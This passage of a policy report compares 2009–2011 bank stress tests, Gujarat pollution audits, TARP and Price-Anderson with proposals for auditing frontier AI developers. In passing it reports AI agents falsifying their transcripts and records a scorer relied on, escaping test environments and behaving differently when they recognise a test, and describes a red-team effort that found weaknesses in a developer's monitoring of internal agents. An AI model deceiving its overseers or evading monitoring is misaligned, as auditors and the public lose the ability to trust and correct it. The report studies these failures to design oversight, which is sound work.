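The scenario in the EU's 2010 stress test was milder than 2009, when the EU economy shrank by 4.2%. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the test did not cover the risk that a bank would run out of cash, and it marked down government bonds only where banks held them for trading. Banks kept most of their government bonds outside their trading portfolios, so the test largely missed losses on these bonds, the risk that worried investors most that summer.

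Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* reports that Allied Irish Banks passed with a ratio of 6.3%. Another 20 banks also passed narrowly, with ratios between 6% and 7%, according to *EU bank stress tests*, a note from the Bank for International Settlements. Four months after the results, European governments and the International Monetary Fund agreed to rescue Ireland, largely because its government could no longer bear the cost of its banks. The 2011 test showed how short of capital the Irish banks had been. In its bad scenario, their average capital ratio would have fallen to −0.1% without the new capital they received in early 2011. With that capital, it was 9.8%.

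The 2011 test was tougher in several ways. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) shows that 20 banks would have failed on their end-2010 figures, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. Only eight failed, because banks in the test raised about €50 billion between January and April, partly to prepare for it. Counting failures therefore understates what the test achieved.

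The European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test assumed that no EU government would default. The authority explained that the EU had committed to preventing a default. Six days after the authority published the results, euro-area leaders agreed that private holders of Greek bonds should take losses.

Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, held many bonds from southern European governments and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. Both Belgian banks in the EBA's test finished above 10%, twice the pass mark. Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (2011) quotes the Financial Times as writing that Dexia had "emerged as one of the safest banks in Europe". Less than 12 weeks after the test, Dexia was close to collapse. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that Andrea Enria, the EBA's chairman, conceded that the test had not reassured markets,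 especially because of how it treated government bonds. Two more banks that passed, Bankia in Spain and SNS in the Netherlands, later also needed public rescues.

Besides the mild scenarios, observers blame the people who checked the figures. The EBA had only 94 staff in 2012, according to the European Court of Auditors, and it did not supervise banks directly. In the 2011 test, it left national authorities to check things like the quality of each bank's loans. Those authorities had overseen the same banks for years, so a very poor result would have exposed their own mistakes.

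The EBA pointed to the lack of a unified supervisor and a common financial safety net in its reply to the auditors, which the Italian news site FIRSTonline quoted. If a test found a huge capital shortfall at an Irish bank, Ireland would have to cover it, and investors already doubted that Ireland could.

Even so, the 2011 test came with more than 900 pages of data on what each bank owned, including its government bonds. Insurance Journal's *Stress Test Puts Banks’ Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (2011) reports that analysts could use the data to run a harsher test, and that realistic losses on the weaker governments' bonds could add at least €40 billion to the capital banks needed, 16 times the official shortfall. European bank shares fell to a two-year low on the next trading day. Careful analysts could learn more than people who read only the list of passes and failures, but they could not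 have done so without the official data.

### Why a government needs money to tell the truth

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models the argument about a safety net. In the model, some banks are good and others are weak, and only the bank itself knows which it is. Every bank has a worthwhile project that it must borrow to fund.

When lenders can't tell which banks are weak, they charge every bank a high interest rate. Good banks refuse to pay it, and their projects never happen. Economists call this a *lemons* problem, after the used-car trade, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one. But if depositors learn that a particular bank is weak, they run, and the bank has to sell its assets at a loss.

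Suppose there are 100 banks, 60 good and 40 weak, each with a project that would earn $10 million. Depositors stay with a group of banks if at least half are good. Good banks can borrow at an acceptable rate if at least three-quarters of their group is good. A run on a weak bank wastes $30 million in forced sales and loses the $10 million its project would have earned, for a total of $40 million.

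| What the government does | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Nobody runs, but the 60 good banks do not borrow | $600m |
| Mild test: a top group of 40 banks (30 good) and a second group of 60 (30 good) | The top group borrows, nobody runs, and 30 good banks in the second group do not borrow | $300m |
| Tough test: 80 banks pass (60 good) and 20 weak ones fail | All 80 borrow, and depositors run on the other 20 | $800m |
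| Tough test, with a guarantee for deposits in the 20 that fail | All 100 banks carry out their projects | Depends on the government's finances |

Suppose the government expects to pay $10 million under the guarantee for each failed bank, or $200 million in total. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues do not count this payment as a loss to society, because it moves money from taxpayers to depositors, but they do count the harm that the extra taxes do. For a government with sound finances, that harm might be $50 million, which makes the tough test by far the best choice. For a heavily indebted government, it might be $350 million, which makes the mild test better, with its loss of $300 million.

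On this view, Europe's mild tests were a reasonable choice for governments that lacked the money to deal with bad news. A government that does not know how many of its banks are weak, and is cautious about extreme outcomes, may avoid a tough test and guarantee new loans to banks instead. In simulations, a poorer government that did this could spend more on average than a richer one that ran the tough test and paid for the occasional bank run.

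Some European evidence fits this pattern. Ireland reported its banks' losses in full only after it had an international rescue package. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also point to the European Central Bank's 2014 review of banks' assets, which they judge was probably as rigorous as the American test. By then, the euro area had a permanent rescue fund.

A backstop is not enough on its own, though. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test left out some risky banks and did not ensure a minimum level of severity for every country. The model also treats the number of weak banks as fixed, so it leaves out moral hazard, which could increase that number in the next crisis.

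### Why confidence came back in 2009

People who credit the test itself disagree about which part of it worked. Morgan's premise is that the panic was basically a shortage of information, and that the test supplied the missing information. Readers who reject this premise can draw a different lesson from the same share prices.

The largest jump came in late February, more than two months before the results. On 24 February Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks formally when it wasn't necessary, and agreed that some banks were too big to fail. The next day the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital. Investors learned that the government would support the weak banks.

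Peristiani and colleagues tried to separate these two pieces of news using credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The Treasury's terms mattered mainly to shareholders, because those terms determined how much of each bank the government might own. A promise not to nationalise also mattered to lenders, who might have lost money in a takeover. The cost of insuring the weak banks' debt fell sharply compared with the stronger banks', so the promise probably explains at least part of the jump. A backstop can work without being used. The Treasury closed its capital programme that November without having invested through it, although it gave GMAC more money through another programme.

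Other policies were also helping. The Fed had cut its interest rate almost to zero in December 2008, and in March 2009 it said it would buy more than $1 trillion of additional bonds. The stock market hit bottom that month, two months before the stress test results. In April, the board that sets American accounting standards relaxed the rules on when a bank must report a fall in the price of its bonds as a loss. That may have improved the banks' reported profits, but it did little to improve their stress test results, because supervisors still chose to write down damaged bonds to market value.

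The share-price study can rule out some of these explanations for particular days. Low interest rates raise the share prices of financial companies in general, and subtracting the movement of the index removes most of that effect. Weak banks' gains relative to strong ones in late February and early May therefore very likely came from the test and the promises attached to it. But the study cannot show how much of the wider recovery the test caused, because subtracting the index also removes that recovery from the data.

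It also cannot separate the effect of the published results from that of the backstop, because investors read the May figures already knowing that the Treasury would cover any capital shortfall. In 2011, Europe published plenty of data but had no common backstop, and bank shares fell. This suggests the backstop mattered, but the European stress scenario was also less credible, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

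### What an AI audit could copy

Much of the American method would work outside banking. A government could examine every frontier developer at once on the same tasks, making it harder for any one company to explain away a bad result. It could also produce its own figures instead of checking the company's, though it would need the staff. SCAP used more than 150 specialists for about ten weeks, while the inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had three investigators on site for six days.

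Officials could also copy the February announcement by saying before an audit starts what will follow from a bad result. A developer that expects an immediate shutdown has a strong reason to resist the auditors. It might cooperate more if it knew that failing meant 30 days to write a repair plan and six months to carry it out, with faster action only for a model that poses an immediate danger. Like the EBA, officials could publish enough data for outsiders to reach a harsher conclusion than the official one.

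The stress test scenario would be much harder to copy for AI. The Fed could compare its loss rate with nearly 90 years of bank records. Nobody has a comparable record of AI failures, so an auditor who wrote a "severe but plausible" scenario for a frontier model would be guessing at what is severe and what is plausible. Test conditions also matter more for AI. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a household does not become more likely to repay its mortgage because the Fed is running a stress test. The agents in the Hugging Face case also falsified some of the records that a scorer used to judge them.

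A Treasury-style backstop would not transfer well to AI either, because money can cover a bank's capital shortfall but cannot by itself make an AI model behave safely. But a backstop is less necessary for an AI audit. In the economic model, a government needs one because bad news starts a run, and an AI developer's customers have no reason to run. A government could therefore publish a harsh audit without first promising money. Investors might still stop funding the developer, but more slowly than depositors withdraw from a bank.

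Governments auditing AI developers could easily repeat the mistakes of the 2010 and 2011 stress tests. European officials left government default out of the scenario because planning for it would have contradicted their own policy. A government that relies on a developer's models, or wants its national companies to win, would have similar reasons to leave awkward cases out of an audit, such as models the company has not released. An audit of OpenAI in June 2026 that covered only products on the market would have missed the research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the July attack.

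## Auditing an AI developer after a failure

The Federal Reserve could run its stress test in 2009 because it already supervised the banks, could set the pass mark, and had specialists to check the figures. No American agency has that kind of authority over AI developers. After the Hugging Face attack, an American official who wanted an audit would have needed OpenAI's agreement or a legal settlement. Several newer arrangements would make outside audits routine, but all let the company choose its auditor.

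### Four sets of rules

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of checks:

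1. Internal controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

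The Accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single way of testing. According to a White House announcement on 3 December, quoted in CNA (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have written the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

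Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's safety requirements, including whether it followed its own *frontier AI framework*, a published document on how it manages catastrophic risks.

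The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would replace state reporting rules with its own, would require two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,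 think it is still unclear what Congress will do about AI.

In Europe, the Code of Practice requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but found none. These evaluations focus on the model. For a wider examination after an incident, the European Commission would use its own power to appoint experts.

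| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act verifiers | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The company, from those with a licence | The company |
| What the auditor asks | Do the controls work as intended? | Did the company follow the law and its own framework? | Are the safeguards good enough? | How risky is the model? |
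| What the public gets | No promise | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The same, and officials can challenge redactions | Summaries, if managing the risk requires them |
| After a bad finding | Board committee oversees repairs | Fine of up to $1m, or $3m for repeats, if the company broke the rules | Written response; emergency order in extreme cases | Commission can investigate, restrict or fine |

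### Who can order an audit after an incident

Nobody can order an audit under the Accord, and an incident would not bring forward the yearly audit in Illinois. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the official in charge could order a new assessment at any time to follow changes in risk, "including after a critical safety incident". This power would cover only the very largest developers, but they include the ones behind the worst incidents of 2026.

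The FRONTIER Act's verification scheme could take a long time to start working. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the department licensed the first one able to take a client, and would never begin if no organisation qualified. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* adds that one line in the bill's definitions creates the post of the official who would write the rules and license verifiers.

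Until Congress acts, a settlement is the most likely route to a compulsory audit in the United States, and Facebook's experience shows how such an audit can go wrong. In 2012 the FTC completed a settlement over Facebook's privacy promises that required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose report on the two years to February 2017 found that the company's privacy controls were working well enough. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a stricter order. The agency can now approve or remove the assessor, who cannot rely mainly on what managers say.

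### Choosing and paying the auditor

When a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own.

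*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of another system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new rules. At those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

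Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall coming from the dirtiest plants.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show which one had the most effect. Smoke is also easier to audit than an AI developer, because it has a legal limit and a technician can measure it again. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that compulsory audits can be almost worthless when the company chooses the auditor and nobody checks the results.

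Illinois and the FRONTIER Act address only part of this problem. For yearly audits, both ban the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and ban payment that depends on the result. Neither stops a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. The FRONTIER Act is stricter with licensed verifiers, who could lose their licence if a model they had approved proved unsafe, unless they had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives them a good reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they face, and Commerce might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three organisations could do the job.

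Lawmakers could copy more of the Gujarat system without much new administration. Illinois will already charge large developers for the cost of running its law, and the same fee could pay the auditors. The bill lets Commerce order a second assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings of the first, which is similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators, and some already work for several developers. It would be simpler to have an official pick the auditor and exclude any that the company had recently paid.

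Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares audits in nine settings, including aviation, financial reporting and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to take more control where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and the company's claims were hard to verify. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, and that private firms audit governance and security under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whose audits work better.

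The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act because the industry's specialists have more capacity and expertise than the government. They do today, but this would be a weaker objection to public auditors if the government were willing to hire those specialists.

### What the auditor can see

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models over the internet, much as a customer would use them. This let them measure what a model could do, but not whether the company's own monitoring would catch it misbehaving.

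In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company did not know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first *embedded assessment* of a frontier developer, meaning that outsiders got access similar to an employee's. The exercise was small, but it tested whether a safeguard worked, which reading the company's safety policy would not have done.

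Charnock and colleagues set out seven decisions that a developer and its evaluators have to make:

| Decision | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, the models' alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, on a par with employees who do similar work |
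| How long to stay | A fixed time, a flexible time, continuously | Continuously |
| When to look | When the developer likes, at intervals, after an event, unannounced | Continuously, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all of them in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
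| Where to take serious concerns | Nowhere, a senior employee, the board, the government | A senior employee and then the board, with government as a later backstop |

Agreeing on audit terms in advance matters most after a failure. A company in crisis expects to be sued, so its lawyers will negotiate over every document. Evaluators who already have access and know the systems can start the same day.

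The developers have since adopted part of this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

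Anthropic's arrangement gives one evaluator deeper access, while OpenAI's brings in a wider range of evaluators but limits each to its own topic. The METR and Redwood inquiry after the July attack was too narrow to examine why managers had missed the warnings, which was a serious weakness. Delay could also matter a great deal after an incident, because a report that arrives three months late may come after the decisions it should inform. Comparing either company's evaluators to bank examiners overstates their independence, because an examiner works for the government and the bank cannot end the posting.

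How much confidence should a reader put in any of these audits? Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels*:

- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak about one particular system. This is the best of current practice.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company.
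- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes.
- At level 4, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

The proposal recommends level 1 as a starting point for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for groups that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. But the scale would also make it harder for an auditor to exaggerate how much it had checked. PwC's report on Facebook would have misled fewer people if it had stated plainly at the top how much it relied on what managers said.

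Level 4 of the scale covers deception by the company but not by AI agents. In the July 2026 attack, the agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Audits after an AI failure therefore also need to check the agents' records, for example by comparing an agent's account of its work with separate logs from the machines it used.

### Deciding whether the company passes

The easiest kind of audit is checking a company against its own framework, but a company with a vague framework will pass. Financial auditors can check companies against accounting rules. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written such standards for the safety of AI models.

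The FRONTIER Act requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects $10 billion of harm and passes the model, while one who puts it at 6% expects $60 billion and fails it. No one has the data to tell which estimate is right, and the company can choose the verifier who would pass its model.

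The formula is also too lenient. A model with an expected harm of $40 billion would pass even if a $1 billion safeguard would cut that harm to $5 billion. A better test would be whether the company has left out any safeguard that would prevent more harm than it costs. Verifiers would still disagree about the numbers, but leaving out a safeguard that everyone agrees is cheap would count against the company.

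Rare failures are also hard to catch by testing. Anthropic's search in July found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 test runs. At that rate, an auditor who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing one, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. If the model also recognised nine out of ten tests as tests and behaved well in all of those, the auditor would need about 700,000 runs for the same chance.

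This is a strong reason to examine records of models' ordinary work, where they had less reason to suspect an audit, rather than rely only on staged tests. The records also cover far more activity than an auditor could stage. But they show only situations that have already come up, so an auditor still needs tests to find out what a model would do with a new opportunity.

The third difficulty is that an AI developer keeps changing what the auditor has examined, whereas most of a bank's loans stay on its books for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. At OpenAI, the first warning sign came on 8 May, and most of the attack was over 66 days later, on 13 July. An auditor who made one short visit a year, on a random date, would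 have had about an 18% chance of visiting in that period. The next visit could still have found the problem in the logs, but too late to help Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act handles change better than the other rules because it would require a verifier who learns that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid to report it within seven days. This only works if the verifier is still monitoring the developer, which is another argument for continuous access.

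### What follows a bad finding

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. The company makes the redactions and must explain them. In Illinois, even the attorney general is entitled only to the redacted copy, although a lawsuit could probably obtain the rest.

The bill would give officials the verifier's full report. They could also ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seems too broad, and the department would have 30 days to decide. Journalists and researchers could not ask for a review. The bill would also let a company redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" as far as reasonably necessary to protect them. The verifier assesses those same mechanisms, so a cautious lawyer could remove most of the useful detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest a good remedy, which is for the evaluator to state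 whether the missing passages affect the conclusions.

A bad audit has small consequences under all of these rules. The Illinois General Assembly capped the fine for a company's first failure to follow its own framework at $1 million, and did not require companies to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about a recommendation, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. A company could be fined $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. The bill contains no similar fine for responding and then ignoring the recommendation, although the department could require some repairs through its regulations.

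Under the bill, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model. Unlike the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, this provision covers models that a company uses only internally. But the bill sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as the state laws, so many findings would be too serious for just a written reply but not serious enough for a suspension. These would probably include agents that keep getting out of their test environment. The bill needs a fixed deadline for repairs in such cases, like the one in the 2009 bank tests.

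### Voluntary or binding audits

Supporters of voluntary audits can point out that these audits have already begun. METR's pilot found weaknesses 21 months before the first Illinois audit is due, and the six signatories of the Accord should have auditors by the end of 2026. A company that invites evaluators may also show them more than the law would require. A law written now might lock in a poor standard. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the "aggressive auditing regime" in the proposed federal legislation.

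The case for binding audits is that a company is least likely to invite a thorough audit after a failure, when it has the most to hide and may face several lawsuits. If the audit is voluntary, the company can narrow its scope or delay it. Voluntary terms also don't cover developers that don't sign. The Accord creates a legal problem that a statute could avoid. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly to agree on standards may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

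The Gujarat experiment should make both sides less confident. The state already required audits before the experiment began, yet most plants that exceeded the smoke limit passed. Auditors began reporting accurately only when someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work. A binding AI audit on the Illinois model could therefore be less informative than a voluntary one with six METR staff inside the company.

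The two approaches can work together. Developers could keep their standing evaluators, who know the systems and can warn of problems early. After a serious incident, an official could appoint a different auditor, paid from a common fund. The auditor would have a power to demand records that the company could not negotiate away. The official would need a list of qualified auditors, and California may soon have one. Crowell & Moring reports that the state passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors.

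## Financial and technical support after a failure

When an audit finds a weakness, the developer normally pays for the repair. It may be least able to afford this just after an incident, when customers are leaving and victims are suing. Governments have rescued banks, an insurer and carmakers in financial trouble, and an AI developer would probably ask for similar help. None of the developers behind the 2026 incidents appears to have needed it, and by October Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

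### Why help a company that has just failed

The usual argument for supporting a failed developer is that other firms depend on it. When Anthropic switched off two models in June, anyone who had built a product on them had to find a replacement. This dependence is a good reason to keep a service running for a few weeks or months, but a weaker reason to save the company, because several rivals sell comparable models. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025 on the grounds that if one large developer failed, others would take its place.

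A developer short of cash may also cut its safety work, since monitoring staff bring in no revenue. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away its research model and delayed its largest training runs. A company that needed a new product to survive might not have taken either step.

If a developer goes bankrupt, the court would generally sell its model weights to the highest bidder, even if another bidder would be more careful with them. The researchers who know how the models misbehave can leave for any rival. These risks are probably the best argument for rescuing the company, but a government could reduce much of the danger by controlling the sale, without giving the company's owners anything.

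The main argument against financial support is moral hazard. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $400 million loss from 10% to 4%. It saves the company $24 million a year on average, so the company buys it. If the government will cover half the loss, the saving falls to $12 million, less than the safeguard costs, so the company doesn't buy it, although an accident would do just as much damage as before.

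Rescues are also unfair to rivals that paid for safeguards, and officials often design the rescues in a hurry. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) counts perceived unfairness and evidence of corruption among the social costs of the 2008 bank rescue. It suggests that governments design such programmes in advance, when they can make more thoughtful and less political judgements.

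### Four forms of support

| Form | Precedent | Who bears the loss | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | US bank rescue, 2008 | Ordinary shareholders, then taxpayers | Dividends, rights to buy shares, limits on pay and share buybacks | $16bn gain for taxpayers |
| Guarantee | Part of Citigroup's assets, 2009 | Citigroup, then public bodies | Citigroup paid with preferred shares | Treasury paid nothing |
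| Emergency loan | The insurer AIG, 2008 | Shareholders, then the public lender | 79.9% public stake, new chief executive | $15bn cost on the Treasury's later aid |
| Liability limit | Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Insurers, then all reactor operators, then victims or taxpayers | Federal licence, compulsory insurance | Insurers paid the Three Mile Island claims |

**Capital.** In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with up to $700 billion. Its largest part bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam, 2021) reports that 707 institutions took $204.9 billion. Each could get up to 3% of its risk-weighted assets, capped at $25 billion. The dividend was 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years to encourage banks to repay. The Treasury also took warrants, rights to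 buy shares later at a fixed price, so that taxpayers would gain if a bank recovered. For the first three years, a bank needed the Treasury's permission to raise its ordinary dividend or buy back its own shares.

Officials worried that taking the money would mark a bank as weak and start a run on it, so they pressed nine large banks, with about 55% of the country's banking assets, to take $125 billion together. The Treasury called the nine "healthy", but one of them, Merrill Lynch, had severe financial problems, according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America*, an audit by the programme's inspector general. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote in its *Note to Treasury, Fed* that the nine chief executives had little say.

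The group announcement did not remove the stigma. Banks complained about the stigma and pushed to leave the programme early, according to a later audit reported by HousingWire. *Bank bailout under TARP in the US* found that share prices fell further at banks that received more money.

The Treasury got back $226.8 billion on the $204.9 billion it had invested. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) puts the gain at about $16 billion, because it discounts the repayments to their value when the investments were made. The office stresses that the government took substantial risks, and that the final cost was near the low end of what officials had expected. TARP as a whole cost $31 billion, almost all of which corresponds to its mortgage programmes. These mostly gave people grants, which are not repaid, to help them keep their homes.

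**Guarantees.** In January 2009 public bodies agreed to share losses on a pool of about $300 billion of Citigroup's assets. Citigroup would absorb the first $39.5 billion, and the Treasury would cover up to $5 billion of further losses. Losses never reached the Treasury's share. A guarantee looks free until the guarantor has to pay, which makes it tempting to politicians and easy to underprice.

The Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion in September 2008 at a high interest rate, and the government took 79.9% of the company and replaced its chief executive. The nine banks that the Treasury invested in a month later got much milder terms. AIG was close to collapse and had no other source of money, whereas the Treasury wanted the banks to take part voluntarily, and harsh terms would have discouraged them.

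The 2009 rescue of the carmakers is in some ways a closer match for AI than any of these. General Motors and Chrysler had suppliers and customers who depended on them, but no depositors who could all withdraw their money at once. The government forced out the head of General Motors, put both companies through bankruptcy, and promised to honour the warranties on new cars so that people would keep buying them. Shareholders in the old General Motors lost nearly everything. TARP's help for the industry cost taxpayers $12 billion.

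**Limits on liability.** Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurers would not fully cover a severe nuclear accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. The scheme now works in layers:

1. The owner of a large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. That brings the total to a little over $16 billion.
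3. Above that, the operators owe nothing. Congress has promised to look for ways to compensate victims in full, but it has not set the money aside.

In return, operators must hold a federal licence, and after a severe accident they give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The second layer also gives each operator a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

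A similar pool for AI would be small. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each owed up to $2 billion after an accident at any one of them, the pool would hold $12 billion. An accident that did $30 billion of damage would leave victims or taxpayers to bear the other $18 billion. Nuclear operators must also have a licence before they get the liability cap. The United States has no licence for frontier models, and the June 2026 executive order expressly declines to create one. Capping developers' liability without a licence would give them the benefit of Price-Anderson without its main condition.

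### What rescue did to risk-taking

Moral hazard is hard to measure because governments rescue banks that are already in trouble. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, avoided part of this problem by using company filings to identify which banks had applied for the 2008 bailout money. Of 521 listed financial firms, 416 applied. Regulators approved 329, and 278 of those took the money.

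They then compared changes at approved banks with changes at similar unapproved banks over the same period. For mortgages, they had records of nearly every application in the country, including rejected ones, so they could tell whether a bank had become less selective or was getting riskier applicants.

Approved banks lent to riskier borrowers than unapproved banks did, but they did not lend significantly more. Compared with unapproved banks, their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the average interest on their corporate loans rose by 23.1%, which is a sign of riskier lending. They also moved money from safe government bonds into riskier securities.

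These banks looked safer on the measure that regulators watched most closely, the ratio of capital to assets, which rose by 13.6% relative to the others. But their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%. They had taken the extra risk within asset categories that the capital rules treated alike.

In the study, 51 banks were approved for government money but never took it, and they increased their risk about as much as the banks that did. Neither the money nor its conditions can explain their increase. A more likely explanation is that approval led the banks to expect the government to protect them next time.

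Regulators did not choose banks at random, so the approved ones might have been heading for more trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to account for this by using banks' ties to politicians on the House finance committees, and got similar results. Those ties affected approval for reasons that had little to do with a bank's health. They left out the 17 largest banks in their data, but including them made little difference.

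Berger, Roman and Sedunov (2017), in *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?*, found a more favourable result with a different measure. They estimated how much each bank added to the risk of the whole system failing, based largely on how short of capital the bank would be in a general crisis. Banks that took bailout money added less to this risk than banks that did not. The effect came mainly from the extra capital, and mostly from larger and safer banks. It was fairly short-lived and may have reversed later.

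Both results can be true because new capital protects a bank's creditors immediately, while riskier loans take years to go bad. The comparison is discouraging for AI because only the delayed harm from riskier behavior carries over. A bank's capital absorbs losses on bad loans before they reach depositors, but a developer's cash does not keep its models out of other people's servers. The money would help only if the company spent it on better safeguards.

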